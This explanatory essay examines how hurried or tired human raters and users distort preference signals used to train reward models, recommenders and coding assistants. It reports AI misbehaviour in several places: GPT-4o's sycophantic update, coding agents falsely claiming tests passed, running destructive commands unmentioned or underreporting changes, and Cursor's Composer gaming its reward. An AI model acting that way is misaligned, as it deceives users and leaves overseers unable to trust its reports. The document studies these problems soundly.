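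Eye movements give more direct evidence. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams and mouse movements to follow 59 online workers as they questioned AI models and judged the answers. On average, people looked most at the early part of an answer, and some barely read the answer at all, even though the researchers had already removed 24 other workers for weak summaries of their conversations. Measures of how people read predicted their choices with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for a reward model that used only the text. People may read more of an answer because they like it, or like it because it was the one they read, and these results don't show which.

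Fatigue may add to the problem. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average number of identical labels in a row grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. The trend was clear for only two of the three people, and labelling sentiment is a different task from comparing answers.

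Raters may also retain little of what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. This makes written justifications weaker evidence that a rater checked the answers, because people wrote equally long ones for the answer they had rejected. It doesn't prove that the choices were arbitrary, since someone can make a sound choice and forget the wording a moment later.

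Wu also trained reward models on data in which he had reversed some of the labels at random. The correlation between reward and length was 0.16 with no labels reversed and 0.39 with half of them reversed, at which point the labels carry no information about quality. Tired raters who choose at random could therefore make a reward model favour length even if none of them favour it themselves. The usual accuracy test would barely reveal the damage, since reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

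Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no preference, because people answer questions on which they have no view. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing people can also change whose preferences remain in the data, as in the experiments on cooperation under time pressure.

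### Training raters to follow a stated rule

If the learner's assumptions about raters are wrong, a designer can change how the raters judge instead of changing the assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a delivery game in which each move loses a point, a coin gains one and reaching the goal gains 50. Participants first learned these rewards, then compared clips of the game. The researchers tried to make them judge either by the points within each clip (partial return) or by how far each clip fell short of the best play (regret).

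| What the researchers changed | Aim: partial return | Aim: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each clip | Closer to the aim | Closer to the aim |
| Taught raters to calculate it | Closer | Closer |
| Taught them in one game, then tested them in another | Closer | No clear change |
| Reworded the question | Slightly closer | No clear change |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had only nine or ten. In most cases the learned reward also produced good play more often. The exception was when people were trained in partial return and tested in the same game. The learned reward was then comparatively poor, even though people had followed the rule.

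In the ordinary game, the researchers replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a later version with random outcomes, they reworded the question to favour one rule, but the new wording moved people significantly towards a different one.

Following a rule also takes effort. People who learned to calculate regret and then learned a second game reported more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned the simpler sum, and the researchers suspect that fatigue explains why the training did not carry over. The experiments changed how people turned a known reward into a choice. They did not test whether training makes people check facts, and the problem with ratings of an assistant's answers is that raters don't check them.

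### Taste or shortcut?

Some users want longer answers, or answers with headings and lists. A list may be easier to follow, and a fuller answer may save the user from asking a second question, so a reward model that favours these features could be right.

One way to test whether a judge prefers length itself or completeness is to change an answer's length without changing its content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave AI judges some answers padded with filler and others with useful material cut out. A judge that prefers length itself will choose the padded answer, while one that prefers completeness will reject the padding but still choose the full answer over the cut one. On a scale where positive scores mean a preference for length, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 on the padded pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Claude still preferred full answers to cut ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues used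 rewritten pairs to test people in a similar way.

Padding tests can't show whether raters pick longer answers because they enjoy them or to avoid the work of checking. To find out, an experimenter has to change how much work checking takes while keeping the answers the same, much as moving café B separates a preference for its coffee from a preference for a shorter walk. For example, half of the raters could receive a reliable fact-check with each pair. In the worked example, raters without this help pick the longer answer 85% of the time when both answers are correct. If they use length only as a shortcut, that rate should fall to 50% with the fact-check. If it stays at 85%, they like longer answers.

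The design of *PrivacyAlign* (2026) could supply this evidence. Its raters judge whether an AI agent's action leaks private information. They commit to an answer, then see an analysis and may revise. The revisions would show how many first answers depended on something the rater had overlooked, although some raters may just defer to the analysis. Researchers could measure that deference by randomly assigning who sees the analysis and sometimes making it wrong.

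Even when a rating reflects a genuine preference, the preference is the rater's, and the user may not share it. A rater can avoid most of the effort of reading two long answers by skimming them, but a user who needs the information has to find it. Asking users after they have used the answer would be a better test of what they want.

### Remedies

Experiments on hurried choices suggest that giving raters more time should reduce noise, but it is expensive. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, having people talk through their reasoning afterwards raised the total to about six minutes per item for one dataset. At the $15 an hour that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid, six minutes costs about $1.50 and 56 seconds costs 23 cents. A company could buy six quick comparisons for the price of one slow one, but in the worked example the wrong long answer would still win, however many quick comparisons the company bought.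 Extra time also doesn't guarantee that a rater will spend it checking.

Help with checking addresses the cause more directly because it reduces the effort required. Its value depends on how reliable it is. If an AI model provides the help, the model's own biases may enter the ratings. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. Asking raters for their own answer first, as *PrivacyAlign* does, at least keeps a record of what they thought without help.

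Experts can check some facts with less effort because they already know them. There are few experts, so *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses their time to improve a written guide that AI models then apply to many cases. Written principles can settle what counts as a good answer, such as whether brevity matters, but they don't make a false date easier to spot. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When judges scored accuracy and other qualities separately, AI judges' ratings improved significantly, particularly on accuracy, but online workers' ratings did not improve significantly.

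Correcting the reward model takes less work than changing the ratings, but the results are mixed. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the forum data, the assistant then gave shorter answers that judges preferred to those from standard training. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, which suggests that it had learned little except length.

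Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was marked as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large drops for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the correction made the reward models favor these features less than people do. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to length or hedging, and removed it. This reduced both biases without much loss of accuracy elsewhere, but did not work well for flattery.

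Length remains a problem in current training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training doubled one model's average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Rescaling the reward kept the average at 1,178 while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Training can shift from length to another cue, so a stable length doesn't prove that the bias has gone. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with and without a penalty for length. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough published evidence to rule out such a shift. They also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can rule it out,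 and recommended examining the answers a model gives after training, including their length, confidence and flattery.

The worked example suggests why this happens. Subtracting 1.73 points from every longer answer leaves the correct and the wrong answer with equal scores, because a reward model that can't judge facts has learned only to score longer answers higher. If raters who didn't check the facts also leaned towards the more confident answer, that answer would score higher after the subtraction.

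## Clicks, acceptances and edits from ordinary use

Unlike paid raters, people using a product are usually busy with something other than judging it, and the company learns from whatever they click, accept or change along the way. These records are cheap and plentiful, and they come from the users themselves instead of someone judging on their behalf. But a busy person often clicks what is nearest and accepts what looks right, so many of the recorded choices were made partly to save effort.

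### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry never runs out of milk, but its owner also can't resist Doritos, and she used to limit how many she ate by buying only small bags. Because the pantry's records show that every bag gets eaten, it orders bigger bags and more of them. It predicts what she will eat accurately, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

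Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem. The designer has data on behaviour and has to infer from it a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. Kleinberg et al. compare this to sonar, where the time an echo takes to return gives a distance only if the operator knows how fast sound travels through water of that temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, a click reveals a preference only with a model of how people come to click. That model is the planner. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, more clicks can't supply it, but Kleinberg et al. hope that psychology can. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, make the same case for algorithms that learn users' preferences.

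Expert judgements have the same problem. Programs that read X-rays usually learn from radiologists' diagnoses, and Kleinberg et al. cite evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. As far as Kleinberg et al. know, developers don't record how long the radiologist had been working, so a program can't learn to give less weight to diagnoses made late in a shift.

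Search engines have partly succeeded in separating effort from preference in click data. People tend to stop reading a page of results once they find something good enough, which saves effort but gives the top results extra clicks. Suppose 100 people look at the first result and 10 click it, while only 20 look at the fifth and 4 click it. The first result gets more clicks, but a larger share of the people who see the fifth click it (20% versus 10%). Researchers used eye-tracking to measure this bias, and search engines improved their rankings by allowing for it.

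Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more. This is a normative assumption, like Peysakhovich's decision to count only the deliberate system's reward. It seems reasonable in the Doritos example, but quick choices can also reflect long practice, and Kleinberg et al. acknowledge that automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones.

### Rankings trained on rushed choices

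Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether a recommender learns different things from quick and slow choices. Participants looked through film recommendations from strangers, three at a time, and picked four films they might watch. The researchers randomly attached the strangers' names, which suggested a race and a gender, to the films, so differences between the films could not explain a tendency to pick those recommended by people like oneself.

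Some participants had 5 minutes, a warning that time was short, and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. The researchers then trained one ranking program on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and tested both on the same set of other participants. The first experiment had 981 people of varied backgrounds, and the second had 753 white men.

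| | Rushed | Unrushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: extra chance of picking an own-group recommendation | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Experiment 1: how much higher the program ranked own-group recommendations | 2.7 places | about 1 place |
| Experiment 2: extra chance of picking an own-group recommendation | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Experiment 2: how much higher the program ranked them | 3.3 places | 1.9 places |

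In the first experiment, the program trained on rushed choices favoured the participant's own group more than twice as strongly. Ranking can also exaggerate a small bias. Participants picked 17.8% of the films recommended by the other group. If they pick 20.9% of otherwise identical films recommended by their own group, a program that sorts by predicted choices will always rank the own-group film first.

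The second experiment is weaker evidence. Neither group of men showed a clear bias, and the rushed men showed less than the others, yet the program trained on the rushed men's choices ranked own-group films higher. Agan and colleagues argue that a program can reveal a bias too small to detect in the raw choices, because it averages out other differences between films and people. But a program can also turn a chance difference in its training data into a consistent rule. So although the 3.3-place difference shows what that program would do to its users, it doesn't show that haste made the men biased.

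Even the first experiment leaves some doubt about people's choices, because the two biases differ by only 1.7 points. A registry entry by Agan et al. (2025), in *Automating Automaticity*, describes a rerun with 3,200 white men, half of them in a comparison where the rushed group gets only one minute. The rerun is designed to detect differences of at least 2.1 points, so it could miss an effect of the original size despite its larger sample. The entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

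Agan and colleagues also studied 662 Facebook users in the United States, who shared their screens and looked at the first 60 posts in their News Feed, rating how much they wanted to see each one that came from a person. Among posts that users rated equally, those from friends of the same race ranked 1.19 places higher. Facebook's list of suggested friends showed no such bias, and in a separate survey, people reported choosing friends more carefully than they react to posts. An audit of 200 users in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims, found a gap of 1.11 places in the News Feed and no clear gap in friend suggestions.

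This pattern fits the theory that hasty behaviour produces biased rankings. But the two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them, and the researchers couldn't see how either one works. The laboratory experiment isolates the effect of haste better, though it uses much smaller programs and has lower stakes.

### When people say what they want to see

If clicks mislead, a company can ask people what they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a study from February 2023 that collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, chosen largely by predicting what the user would react to, and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. Users saw all the tweets in random order and said whether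 they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this algorithm, so for political content, time spent conflicts with users' stated wishes.

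Milli and colleagues then built a third set from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's set. But most of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

On Facebook, users' ratings showed little bias by race or religion, so ranking by those ratings would reduce the bias in the feed. On Twitter, ranking by ratings could instead increase users' exposure to their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately as well as automatically. If so, a designer who assumed that every own-group bias came from haste would remove something users want. The Twitter result depends on a pool of only about 20 tweets per person, which may have held few polite tweets from the other side.

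A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares different kinds of reaction. The researchers asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring and tradition, and measured which values the posts in each person's feed expressed. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but posts the algorithm promoted tended to go against them (−0.15).

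Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Writing a reply takes more effort than tapping a heart, so, like the long walk to café B, it shows a stronger motive. But the motive may be to argue with the post, so a learner can't treat effort as a measure of approval. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, and Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether they cause the mismatch.

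### Accepting a suggestion before checking it

AI assistants collect similar signals. The code editor Cursor suggests what a programmer might type next, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains its suggestion model on these key presses. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

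In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 0.25, so the model should show a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. With a reward of a for acceptance and −b for rejection, the threshold is b/(a + b). Here b represents a convenience cost, because an unwanted suggestion distracts the programmer. The actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's length.

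The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited mainly from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss.

In this simplified version, the signal includes nothing after the key press. Suppose one kind of suggestion is correct 30% of the time, plausible but faulty 30%, and obviously wrong 40%. Let a correct suggestion be worth 0.75 to the programmer, a rejected one −0.25, and an accepted faulty one −1.25, because she has to track down the fault later.

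| | Accepted | Reward from key presses | Average value to the programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She checks before accepting | 30% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| She accepts now and checks later | 60% | 0.35 | −0.25 |

The reward matches the suggestions' value to her when she checks them first, leaving aside the time spent checking. If she is in a hurry, the same suggestions earn seven times the reward and leave her worse off than no suggestions would. Training on her hurried key presses would make such suggestions more common.

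A time limit on the signal can make this worse. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, from the open-source project RLinf, describes a similar system that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The system would record a rejection from a programmer who reads a long suggestion for 12 seconds and then accepts it, but would count one who accepts at a glance as satisfied.

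Cursor now applies the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a process that can release a new version every five hours. They compared versions partly by what happened after the model made an edit. In one test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures can detect faults that a programmer notices soon after the edit. But users usually respond within an hour, so the measures would miss a fault that appears the following week. An edit may also stay in the code because nobody has looked at it.

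### What an unedited draft shows

People also correct an assistant's work, and a correction can be more informative than an acceptance because it shows what they wanted instead. The parts they leave alone are harder to interpret. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, points out that doing nothing can be one of a person's options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot should infer that continuing would have been worse. Leaving a draft unedited is also a choice, and it saves the effort of editing.

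Suppose an assistant drafts an email with three flaws. The user fixes each flaw only if the improvement is worth more to her than the effort.

| Flaw | Loss if she leaves it | Effort of fixing it | What she does | What this shows about the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong meeting date | 10 | 3 | Fixes it | More than 3 |
| Tone too stiff | 2 | 3 | Leaves it | Less than 3 |
| Twice as long as it should be | 4 | 6 | Leaves it | Less than 6 |

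A learner that treats the email she sends as exactly what she wanted will conclude that she likes long, stiff emails, and will write more of them. But a flaw she leaves alone, like a default that nobody changes, shows only that the flaw bothers her no more than fixing it would. If she is late and her effort counts for four times as much, the effort of fixing the date comes to 12 points, so she sends the wrong date as well.

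Like the delivery robot, the assistant can do the work at almost no cost, so it should fix the tone even though she wouldn't.

The designer can measure how much the tone matters by making it easier to change. With β = 1, the log odds that the user edits the tone are 2 − 3 = −1, so she edits it 27% of the time. If the assistant shows a stiff version and a friendly one side by side, choosing either takes the same effort, so the log odds that she picks the friendly one are 2, and she picks it 88% of the time.

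Edits can also become less informative as an assistant improves, because she has to notice a flaw before she can fix it, and noticing takes effort. Suppose reading the draft properly takes 1 point of effort, and finding a wrong date saves her 10 − 3 = 7 points. Reading is worthwhile only if the chance of a wrong date is above 1 in 7, or about 14%. When 20% of drafts have the wrong date, she reads them all and corrects one in five. When the assistant improves and only 5% are wrong, she stops reading and corrects none. Someone who saw only her edits could conclude that the errors had disappeared, when one email in twenty still goes out with the wrong date.

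### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

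One of the update's several changes added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

Changes that look harmless alone can have this effect together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0, while thumbs ratings give them 0.2 and 0.8. If the company adds the ratings to the main reward, the honest answer still scores higher, 1.2 to 0.8. If it halves the main reward without adding the ratings, the honest answer scores higher, 0.5 to 0. If it does both, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7.

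Feedback from ordinary use also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. A small user trial suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

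OpenAI's account shows that the combined update made the model more sycophantic, but not how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The company doesn't report a test that removed only those ratings, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The account also doesn't show that people rated agreeable answers highly to save effort, since they may have enjoyed them. But a thumbs-up takes one tap, and users usually give it before trying the advice, so most ratings can't reflect whether the advice worked.

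### Do coding assistants copy their users' shortcuts?

A programmer with a deadline may skip the tests that would show whether her code works. If running them takes 10 minutes of her time and has a 5% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise take her two hours to fix, they save her 6 minutes on average, which is less than they take, so she skips them. If an assistant can run the tests while she does something else, and this takes only 1 minute of her attention, it should run them. An assistant that learned from her behaviour that tests don't matter would skip them even though they now save her more time than they take.

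Different papers from 2026 support different parts of this account. Programmers take shortcuts when they review an assistant's work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar AI-written code hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who automatically accepted an AI agent's changes understood the code less well than people who reviewed each file. That comparison included only 27 people, who chose how carefully to review, so it doesn't show that automatic acceptance caused the difference.

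People who use automatic approval aren't always careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned when the agent needs checking. A learner that counted only approvals couldn't distinguish their trust from a beginner's haste.

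Coding agents also take shortcuts. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and coding tools on small programming jobs, each with a proper solution, a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check. One measure counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or changed files and reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of its 18 runs and Claude Code in 2 of 18, while most of the others never did.

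The agents could have learned their shortcuts from a reward that failed to penalise them, so this evidence doesn't show that they learned them from hurried users. Composer learned two shortcuts this way. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer produced a broken command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

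The second shortcut moves work from the assistant to the user, who has to answer the questions. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and 13 worried about subtle faults that pass review. Ignoring the effort of answering in the reward will encourage the assistant to ask too many questions, but it will be encouraged to guess if every question is penalised.

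Researchers could test for copying directly by borrowing the design of the film experiment. They could train two copies of the same assistant on similar tasks, one on sessions in which programmers had a randomly assigned deadline and the other on sessions without one. If the first copy then skipped more software tests than the second when nobody was in a hurry, it would have learned the shortcut from its users.

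### Asking later, explicit signals and more time

The simplest remedy is to ask people again once they know how things turned out. Agan and colleagues propose that a company survey a small sample of people, measure the gap between what they click and what they say they want for each type of content, and use it to correct the rankings for everyone. Suppose people click 8% of angry posts but say they wanted to see only 3%, while they click 5% of recipes and say they wanted to see 6%. Angry posts rank first by clicks, but recipes rank first after the correction.

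*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers believed that Cursor had cut their task time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code. The tools have improved since then, but the result shows that people answering a survey can badly misjudge a path cost. A company that wants to know whether its assistant saves time should measure the time. Surveys are better suited to questions such as whether the user is happy with the result.

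Platforms can collect explicit signals of what users value without a survey. Milli worked with Twitter on a method that uses its "See less often" button as an anchor. The method assumes that people almost never value a tweet if they press the button on it, then uses the pattern of other reactions to estimate how strongly each reaction indicates value. Using data on millions of users, the method ranked a retweet as better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as better evidence than a click. It does not assume that people like every tweet they leave alone, which matters because most people won't bother to press the button.

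However, the anchor has to be right, as with the option to stay at home in the café example. Someone might press "See less often" on a valuable but upsetting news story. The GPT-4o episode shows that an explicit signal, such as a thumbs-up, isn't necessarily a considered one. Negative signals may be safer. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but made no corresponding claim about a thumbs-up.

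The third remedy is to collect some choices when people aren't in a hurry. In the first film experiment, extra time reduced the ranking program's bias from 2.7 places to about 1. A designer could estimate what people would choose with even more time, but the answer depends on the assumed curve. Suppose the rushed choices rate 2 on a scale of how automatic they are, and the unrushed ones rate 1. A straight line through biases of 3.1 and 1.4 points gives −0.3 at zero, a slight preference for the other group. If the bias instead shrinks by the same proportion at each step, 0.6 points remain at zero. Kleinberg et al. point out that choosing the right curve requires a psychological model.

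More time may not help with temptation, because a person who has plenty of time may still eat the Doritos. Letting people choose in advance works better. Milli studies a model in which a person first picks a menu and later, under temptation, picks an item from it. If the learner ignores temptation, it can't recover what she wanted beforehand from the items she picks, but it can by asking her to compare menus, as long as she foresees her own temptation. The smart pantry could ask its owner on Sunday which snacks it may stock, and treat what she eats on Friday night as evidence about her weaknesses.

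For coding assistants, a trial period would have to include people who are normally too busy to take part. If only programmers with spare time volunteered, the company would learn only how those programmers choose, which is the selection problem from the experiments on cooperation. It could instead pick users at random and pay for an extra hour of review. In the example of faulty suggestions, acceptances would fall from 60% to 30%, and the company would learn that half of the hurried acceptances should not have earned a reward.
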